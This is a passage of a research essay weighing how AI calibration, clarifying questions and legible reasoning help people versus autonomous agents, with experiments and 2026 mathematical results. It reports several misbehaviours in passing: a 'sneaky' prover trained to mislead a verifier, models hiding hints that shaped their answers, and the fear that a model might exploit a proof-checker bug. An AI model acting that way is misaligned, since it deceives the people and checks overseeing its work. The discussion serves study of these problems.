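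Li and colleagues attribute the weak early estimates to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, so their confidence halfway through often referred to an approach they later dropped. They changed direction less often on command-line coding tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones. On those tasks, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These agents may have ranked their attempts better than Kaddour's reviewers because they could run commands and see the results.

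An agent can use this ranking to get more right answers by itself. Li and colleagues made agents start over whenever their final confidence was below 90%, and told them that their previous answer was probably wrong. Accuracy rose with each extra attempt allowed, up to ten. For a similar number of steps, this worked better than making agents stop and reconsider whenever their confidence fell during an attempt. The agents' final calibration error was still 0.34, but they benefited because their confidence estimates, though far too high, ranked attempts well.

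Training can also improve agents' estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks and scored its confidence at each step against the eventual outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward used. Much of that drop came from learning that most attempts fail. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The model also got better at ranking steps by their chance of success. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share leading to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

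The trained model completed about 20% of the household tasks, the same as before training. It stated its confidence after choosing each action, and no rule used that confidence to stop or retry, so better estimates had little opportunity to help. On a second set of tasks, its success rate rose from 15% to 26%, but the training also rewarded success directly, so better calibration may not have caused the rise.

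An agent can be uncertain about the user's request as well as about its own work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has agents report the two separately, so that they can decide when to ask the user a question.

### Has calibration kept pace with accuracy?

Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year comparison of calibration and accuracy on long tasks. The three coding agents above predicted success 2 to 3.5 times as often as they achieved it, but newer models have replaced them.

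Even a shrinking gap between predicted and actual success would be hard to interpret. A model that always predicts 75% success is 40 points overconfident when it succeeds 35% of the time. If better training raises its success rate to 75%, it becomes perfectly calibrated without learning anything about which attempts will fail.

Damani and colleagues found something similar. Training a model only for correct answers on multi-step questions raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Training with RLCR instead gave a calibration error of 0.21 and an accuracy of 56.2% on those questions. A fair test of whether calibration is keeping pace would therefore use unfamiliar tasks and report the ranking as well as the calibration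 error.

### What only human readers need

Software can apply a 90% threshold exactly, but people may not. In the earlier example, a reader using a perfectly calibrated model gains 250 by acting only on the answers at 95%, but loses 1,250 by acting on every answer. Readers can also be too cautious, like the people who would have scored higher if they had accepted GPT-4o's answers more often.

Good ranking helps people as well as agents. Guo and colleagues cite work by Li and Steyvers (2025) showing that a less accurate AI can improve a team's performance if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. But the training experiments described here didn't include human readers, so they can't show whether people treat a stated 90% as nine chances in ten.

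How a model words its uncertainty matters more to people than to software. "Probably" may mean 60% to one patient and 90% to another. A model can also express uncertainty by being less specific. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, "sometime in autumn" is a safer answer than "September 30". A reader may find the vaguer answer useful, but a benchmark that requires the exact date gives it no credit. Damani and colleagues describe an earlier method that rewards a model based on how confident a listener thinks it is. This trains the impression a reply gives, which a numerical confidence score doesn't measure.

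The timing of warnings matters because interruptions take up people's attention. When Li and colleagues treated any confidence below 90% as a warning of failure, warnings halfway through a task were correct 64% of the time. Since 62% of all attempts failed, a person interrupted at that point would have learned almost nothing about whether the attempt would fail. Warnings at the end were correct 88% of the time.

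### How much calibration helps autonomous agents

Better ranking probably has a spillover ratio near 1. A doctor can use it to choose which answers to check, and an agent can use it to choose which attempts to repeat. Each can gain a similar amount by following the same rule. The agent may gain more, because it can retry easily and always applies the threshold.

Correcting the overall level of confidence should help people more than agents. A patient who sees one answer marked 90% has to accept the number as given, while a developer with records of an agent's past attempts can find that those marked 90% succeed only 65% of the time and adjust the agent's threshold. But the developer could use the same records to correct the number before the patient sees it, so people may not need a better model to get this benefit.

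Reliable confidence estimates also make it easier to leave agents unsupervised. By a rough calculation from Li and colleagues' averages, about 68% of the attempts that finished with at least 90% confidence were right, compared with 38% of all attempts. An accuracy of 68% is too low for most work, but if it reached 99%, a company could accept those results automatically and have people review only the rest. People would then make fewer decisions, even if the agent's overall success rate stayed the same.

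Even a funder who worries about autonomy would welcome some of these gains, because an agent that accurately estimates its chance of failure can stop before causing damage. Ordinary scores for agents working alone don't reflect this benefit, because stopping counts as a failure.

The evidence that confidence estimates help agents is fairly good, but none of these studies measured both solo and assisted gains from the same improvement, so the ratio between them is an estimate. Calibration should not count as an ability that mainly serves people. A funder who wants to help people without advancing autonomy should support research on how models communicate uncertainty and how readers respond to it, rather than research on making the estimates more accurate.

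## Asking clarifying questions

A model that doesn't know what a person wants can ask. Some of the largest gains researchers have measured come from agents that question a client first and then do all the work alone, even though asking looks like the most purely assistive of the eight abilities, since someone has to answer.

### The parts of the ability

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent writing a quarterly report. The agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To avoid this, it has to notice that "quarterly" has two meanings and judge whether the difference would change the report. It then has to choose what to ask and when, and use the answer correctly.

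An agent with nobody to ask still needs to notice gaps in its instructions and judge whether they matter. If it notices the two meanings, it can search the company's files for earlier reports or state its assumption at the top of the table. If it judges that both meanings give the same figures, it can move on. It has to decide what to look up and apply what it finds, but it doesn't have to word a question for a busy person or interpret a vague reply.

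An agent can also judge whether a gap matters without a person's help. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that generates programs based on different answers to a possible question. The agent keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. With a limit of five questions, this method balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than three other methods did, for all four coding agents tested. An agent working alone could use the same comparison to find out which of its assumptions are worth checking.

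### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means calendar quarters and a 30% chance that they mean fiscal quarters. The report is worth 100 if the agent uses the right ones and nothing if it doesn't. Guessing calendar quarters is therefore worth 70 on average, and asking first raises that to 100, a gain of 30. If the user's lost time and the distraction amount to a loss of 5, the agent should ask.

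Now suppose the user has gone home and won't answer until the next morning. The delay reduces the value of asking from 100 to 60, which is less than the expected value of guessing, so the agent should guess.

If the more likely interpretation of a request has probability *p*, the task is worth *V*, and asking a question reduces that value by *c*, the agent should generally ask when (1 − *p*)*V* > *c*. For a task worth 100, if asking reduces the value by 5, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure of the interpretation. If asking reduces the value by 40, it should ask only if it is less than 60% sure.

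| Situation | Gain from asking | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is at the keyboard | 30 | 5 | Ask |
| Answer comes next morning | 30 | 40 | Guess |
| Answer comes next morning, and a wrong report does damage worth 50 | 45 | 40 | Ask |
| Answer comes next morning, but other work fills the night and cuts the cost of delay to 10 | 30 | 10 | Ask |
| User is at the keyboard, but the agent fails half the time even with the right reading | 15 | 5 | Ask |

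The model makes the same 70% estimate in the first two rows, but asks in one and guesses in the other. How often a model asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it can ask. An answer is worth less to an agent that can't do the work, as in the last row. As agents become more capable, each answer can become more valuable, although they may also guess right more often.

### Removing information from long tasks

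To test these decisions, researchers need tasks with known gaps. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made such tasks from three existing benchmarks. A language model divided each instruction into pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. It rated each piece from 0 to 1 on how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it, then ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability). This resembles the asking rule, because a piece scores highly only if it matters and the agent probably can't guess it.

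Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two pieces and had agents attempt what was left. They called the gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if agents reliably succeeded. They threw out versions that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent has no reason to question. Agents attempted the remaining 285 incomplete tasks with and without a simulated user who could supply the missing details.

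The table gives the share of tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests how well models use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests how well they repair real programs.

| Benchmark | Model | Attempts with a question | Success, no user | Success, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
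| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Pu and colleagues chose MCP-Atlas tasks that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 both completed when given full instructions. With a detail or two removed, each model failed more than half of the tasks, but asking questions recovered over half of the lost successes. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but gained less from each. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 gained as many points as GPT-5.2 while asking far fewer questions.

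Pu and colleagues also varied how available the user seemed. They told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Help from the waiting user raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 points, and help from the executive raised it by 16.7. Sonnet asked the executive fewer than half as many questions but kept about two thirds of the benefit, so it probably dropped its less useful questions first.

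### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues gave three of the same models incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, and let them ask questions at any point. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had recorded rates of 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively, on incomplete tasks from the same benchmark. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and their set-ups may have differed in other ways. The gaps between their results are too large for either set of figures to measure a fixed trait of the models.

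Such differences come partly from an agent's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Each combination of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

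Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while those in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. Changing the harness affected the rate more than changing the model did, though most of the harness effect came from NullClaw. A company that wants its agents to ask more can therefore raise the rate somewhat by changing the harness or the instructions, without a more capable model.

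### Which gaps agents notice

Agents in Huang and colleagues' study often failed to ask about a missing rule, such as a ban on reading certain files, because they could keep working without it. Nobody answered the questions the agents did ask, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

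| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a rule | Estimate if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents finished as many tasks when the instructions left out the constraint as when they included it, but they broke the unstated rule every time. They seldom asked questions, so having a user available to answer would have helped little. It is partly unfair to fault the agents for this, since people also break rules that nobody has mentioned. But an agent working overnight without the constraint would give its owner no sign that anything was wrong, whereas an agent without a goal usually produces nothing. The estimates also assume that the user's reply would supply all the missing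 information.

Vague wording can also hide a missing detail. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt the agent's performance more than deleting it. The phrase suggests that the agent should know which file is meant, and the agent often confidently picked one.

Matsnev tried to help agents notice incomplete requests by separating doubt about the request from doubt about the next action. A shopping agent that gives a single confidence figure may report 50% because forty shirts look alike or because the shopper never gave a colour, and only the second problem calls for a question. Matsnev prompted agents to rate their doubt about the request before acting: 0 if the request was complete, 0.5 if it left a preference open, and 1 if it lacked critical details. Agents had to ask a question if the rating was 0.5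 or higher.

Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them incomplete. The score combined the share of an agent's questions that concerned incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks it asked about. On household tasks, the average score was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. Four of the five models caught more gaps in the household tasks, such as an instruction to put a mug "somewhere", than in the shopping tasks, such as a missing colour. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household tasks but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping tasks.

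Getting better at noticing incomplete requests didn't help the agent complete more tasks. Across these two benchmarks and three with ordinary instructions, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with a single confidence figure to 27.0% with the separate ratings. This drop could be due to chance, but Matsnev also found failed runs in which the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do, a problem Matsnev calls "capability dilution". Training the ability into the model might avoid this, since the agent wouldn't have to work through extra instructions at every step.

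### When an answer comes too late

Gulati and colleagues also measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, stopped the agents from asking questions, and sent the missing detail partway through, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV". They timed this message by the number of actions the model usually needed with complete instructions. In the table, a task again counts as a success if one of three attempts succeeded.

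| Missing detail | Known from the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it halfway through was worth little. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work already depends on the missing detail. If actions can't be undone, an answer is worth at most its initial value times the share of the work so far that doesn't depend on it. In the report example, the answer was worth 30 at the start. If 60% of the agent's actions so far depend on the wrong quarters, the answer is now worth at most 12.

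In Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got an answer after 90% of the usual number of actions still did better than agents that got none, by 25 points for answers about goals and 12 for answers about inputs. This contradicts their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. Late answers may have helped there because agents can rewrite code. If so, an agent that is good at undoing its mistakes can also wait longer to ask. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

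When the models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the task on average, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Gulati and colleagues consider this far too late for questions about goals. But the tasks, which came from TheAgentCompany, were so hard that supplying the goal at any point made no reliable difference. The models may ask earlier on tasks where an early answer would help.

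### Relying on people less, and better

As agents improve, they may turn to people less often, either because they no longer need help or because they ignore someone who could help. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish these explanations. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze and tried to get either figure to the exit in as few turns as possible. Each turn, the model could move its own figure or hand the move to the person. The researchers changed the starting positions to control which of the two had the shorter route.

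Each model first attempted the mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B each solved at least 98% of them, while the older Command R solved 22%. The table shows how often each model gave its first move to the person.

| Model | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
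| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Averaged over the three conditions, Command R involved the person in 42.5% of first moves and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.5%. Sol's lower rate was mostly a correct division of labour, because it turned to the person almost exactly when that saved moves. Command R involved the person with little regard to who was closer, so its higher average does not show that it was the better collaborator.

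The result is limited because four of the paper's authors played the human part in all 480 games, and only one of the four models was weak. Handing over a move also differs from asking a question, since the model could see the whole maze and never needed information from the person. The experiment tests whether a model can identify when involving a person is worthwhile, which is the judgement behind the asking rule, but not whether it can work out what to ask.

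### What deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's chart shows that Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.

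Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it stopped to get test results or other diagnostic information, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops.

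Later data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, collected up to September 2026 from open-source developers who agreed to share them. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The paper reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, even though the longest turns lasted almost an hour. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, often to correct the agent or report a failure. An earlier question might have prevented some of those corrections, but nobody has counted how many.

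The two sources don't necessarily conflict, because the 16.4% applies only to the hardest tasks and the developers in *SWE-chat* are a small group of early adopters. Anthropic's figures also predate August 2026, when the company stopped requiring users on most plans to approve each action by default, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither source can show whether agents asked when they should have, because that would require knowing what each user wanted. But Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its staff went from stepping in 5.4 times a session to 3.3 times, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As in the maze, less human involvement coincided with better work.

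### Does better asking extend autonomy?

The most direct evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid the freelancer at least $4,000. An agent receives the client's incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software with no further contact, and automatic tests check whether the result meets every requirement.

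Without asking any questions, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%. When they could question the client first, they passed 49% and 39%. With the complete requirements, they passed 75% and 71%. Asking better questions and understanding the answers better could therefore add up to 26 percentage points for Luna and 32 for GLM without any improvement in programming. Most of this remaining gap probably comes from what the agents didn't ask, because across nine models, agents misunderstood only 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

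These gains are probably larger than a company would see. The tests required particular input and output formats, which an agent often couldn't know without asking, so the scores without questions were bound to be low. The simulated client knew every requirement, and a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it. Real clients forget things and change their minds. The instructions also told agents to clarify important details, so the results don't measure how often agents would ask unprompted.

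The building phase is autonomous, but a strict solo score would miss this gain entirely, because with nobody to ask, Luna would pass about 6% of the tasks however good its questions became. The spillover ratio would then be close to zero. As with the best man's speech, a fairer solo test would supply what only the person knows. In this case, it would let the agent ask its questions at the start and then work alone. By that measure, asking better questions probably helps agents at least as much as it helps people in conversation, though no study has measured both gains from the same improvement.

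Asking also gives people more control over what agents do. Anthropic describes an agent's decision to stop and ask as a kind of oversight, and trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. A funder who mainly fears agents acting against their users' wishes therefore has good reason to support this work. But a funder who wants to limit how much work people hand over to agents should expect better questions to increase it, because people who have answered an agent's good questions early on have less reason to check on it later.

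Some questioning skills do mainly help people. Participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. A model can learn to draw these details out of a worried patient, perhaps by training on simulated conversations. In *LHAW*, a language model reviewed the questions that agents asked people and found faults in 45% to 97% of the attempts that included a question, depending on the model tested. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. A patient may answer the first and forget the rest, though a simulated user can answer them all at once.

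## Legible reasoning

Once a model has the information it needs, it usually writes out its working before it answers, mainly because this helps it get the answer right. Legible working can also help users, who can read it and find mistakes, although in mathematics computers can now confirm even results that no person understands. Whether better reasoning text helps people or agents depends on which of its properties a developer improves.

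### Readable, faithful and checkable

A model's written reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A result is checkable if someone can confirm it without following the reasoning. Each of these three properties can hold without the other two.

| Example | Readable | Faithful | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor mentions liking one antibiotic. The model recommends it for that reason but gives a clear argument about drug interactions. | Yes | No | No |
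| The model compares antibiotics in pages of private abbreviations, and this comparison determines its choice. | No | Yes | No |
| The model answers that 8,051 = 83 × 97, after a page of garbled arithmetic that played no part in the answer. | No | No | Yes |

How easily a person can check a model's answer depends on the task as well as the model. Anyone can check the product of 83 and 97 by multiplying them, but no quick test shows that an antibiotic is the safest choice for a patient.

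Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to judge, because a reader sees the model's written reasoning but not the process behind it. Researchers can test it by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its written reasoning has left out part of why it chose that answer. When Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, though both models are now old.

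### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it writes. To answer 47 × 86 immediately, it has to produce 4,042 without writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is easier, and the text serves as a memory that it can read back when it adds the two numbers. This may be why training on written reasoning worked better than training on answers alone in the *STaR* experiment.

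Models learn to write from text that people wrote, so their written reasoning is mostly readable at first. This initial legibility comes without separate effort, as a by-product of better performance.

Further training can make a model's reasoning less legible. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards clear and obscure working equally, so it does nothing to stop a drift into private shorthand, even if both styles are equally accurate. If shorthand is more accurate, reinforcement learning will push the model towards it. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right when it writes clearly and 84% when it uses shorthand. If the developer adds a bonus *w* for clear working, clear solutions earn 0.80 + *w* on average and shorthand earns 0.84, so the model keeps writing clearly only if *w* is above 0.04. The developer then gives up four percentage points of accuracy.

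In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

### Training for readability

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reverse this loss by training a model to write for a weaker reader. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

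As training went on, people who had taken no part in it and had limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Skill at writing for a reader evidently also helps a model mislead that reader, so the benefit depends on the model's objective.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover trained this way got about 60% of grade-school mathematics problems right, while a model trained only for correct answers got about 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

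Kim and Lee argue that the original game mixed two goals, correctness and checkability. They call a prover checkable if some verifier accepts all its correct solutions and never accepts a solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. A prover can meet that standard and still get many problems wrong. They therefore trained one model, the solver, only to find right answers, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it.

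| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both goals | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost the whole tax. But the single prover could not do rough work before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of its low score. Developers might avoid some of the tax by letting a model think in rough notes first. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Kim and Lee did not test human readers, and report only that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

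They also use "faithful" in a weaker sense than the one above. They count their translator as faithful if its output ends with the solver's answer, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. The translator may still replace the solver's actual reasoning with a tidier version. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to check the answer, but no one can tell from the translation whether a hint influenced the solver.

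The translator is an unusually promising design for helping people without advancing autonomy. It changed the solo score by a tenth of a point, so if it helps people catch errors, its spillover ratio is about zero. The single prover's ratio would be negative, because its solo score was 35 points below the solver's. Both estimates assume that the designs help human readers, which Kim and Lee did not measure.

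### Discovery first, understanding later

In 2026, AI models settled many open problems in mathematics, and people often confirmed the results before they understood them.

One of these problems, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map is reversible in a small region around every point, it must be reversible overall, so that no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026, work with Claude Fable led to a counterexample that takes three numbers and returns three.

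Its third output is 2*z*<sub>1</sub> − 3*z*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*z*<sub>2</sub> − *z*<sub>1</sub><sup>3</sup>*z*<sub>3</sub>. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. It is also 0 at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and at (0, 0, −1/4). The other two outputs also match at these points, so the map sends all three points to the same point. Another short calculation shows that the map is reversible around every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

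None of this explains why the formula works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that it looks like a "massive miracle". The second calculation could have produced more than a thousand unwanted terms, but they all cancel.

Tao then explains most of what seemed miraculous. Three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic factor multiply to give the cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), one for each root that can go into the linear factor. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so someone who starts from one pair can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near each pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

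The last step restricts the pairs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for one of three types of restriction, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, likewise explain which terms appear in the formula but not their coefficients. Tao published an account within a day or so of the announcement, and used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. AI assistance can therefore also help people understand AI's findings faster.

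Other results needed more rewriting. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), gives a method that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save about 1% of the work. The result is valuable mostly for what people can learn from it, and they would learn little from a proof they couldn't read.

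In its version of the proof, the model reinvented tools it could have cited and used algebraic language it didn't need. Non-experts couldn't read it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the proof well enough to fix these faults, replace a method that relied on random choices with one that didn't, and extend the proof to a problem that may be harder.

Vassilevska Williams then tested two publicly available models. In 2023, a doctoral student had written up an approach to a related set of conjectures that the two of them had tried without success. Given these notes and two published papers, Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in about 27. After one more prompt, each model found an algorithm from which the 3SUM result follows by known steps. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. Each model had only one run with the notes, and the notes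 supplied an idea as well as a clear text. Still, the models succeeded only when they had notes that one person had written for another.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two researchers soon posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm, and recommends starting with one of them. Anthropic published its own computer-checked refutation, but the page for its *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

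### What a machine-checked proof replaces

Most of these checks use Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust its author, whether a person or a model.

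Human users still have to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The sample code looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero. A different mistake could make a statement trivially true, and Lean would then accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

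Some theorem statements are far longer. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, has met nobody who claims to have checked all the definitions for the most unusual groups. The definitions need to be legible even if no one ever reads the proof, because they determine what it proves.

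OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts shows how easily readers can misunderstand what a computer has checked. According to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw it beside the manuscript could easily have assumed that it did.

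A readable proof and a machine-checked one can also be different proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the Lean proof released with it. If they're right, the Lean code establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct. A translator's tidy solution can differ from the solver's actual reasoning in the same way.

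The kernel could contain a bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the fear that a model might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this unprompted. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that Lean has responded by including several separate checkers, one of which comes with a proof that its rules are consistent. People then have to trust a few much smaller programs instead of millions of lines of proof.

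The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November depended entirely on this kind of checking. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Lean's main library already had a standard statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to work out whether Alpöge had stated it correctly. Software compared the two statements, several checkers accepted the proof, and the Lean community certified it the next day. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

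In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so code like this doesn't qualify. But the hypothesis is still proved, and mathematicians can safely rely on it. Their argument works better as an explanation of why mathematicians want proofs. Tao (2026) had warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The equations already worked well enough for weather forecasts, so the main benefit of solving the problem would be new ideas.

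Readers therefore don't have to trust the reasoning in a machine-checked proof, but they still need to understand it. AI-assisted results can come with both a machine-checked proof and one that people can read. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results that appeared on the same day by how well people had understood them. The result on the Euler equations of fluid flow, which had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version, ranked first, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last.

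### Whom each property serves

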